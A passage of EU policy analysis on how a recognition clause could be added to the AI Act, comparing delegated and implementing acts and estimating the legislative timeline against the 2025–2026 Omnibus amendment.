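The Omnibus provision on product laws is a useful model for the scope of recognition, because it requires the Commission to specify which requirement it is limiting and under what conditions. But it uses delegated acts, which the European Parliament or the Council can veto. The Commission makes equivalence and adequacy decisions through implementing acts, which would suit recognition better because the Commission would be applying a test that legislators had already set. Legislators who distrusted the Commission's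 judgment might still insist on a veto.

The rule on ending a decision belongs in the Act itself, where it would bind every Commission until the Parliament and the Council changed the law.

The Commission would have to propose the amendment, and the Parliament and the Council would have to agree on it. They moved quickly on the Omnibus, which took about eight months from the Commission's proposal in November 2025 to the amended Act of July 2026. A recognition clause would probably take longer, because it would have no approaching deadline like the one the Omnibus faced for the high-risk rules.
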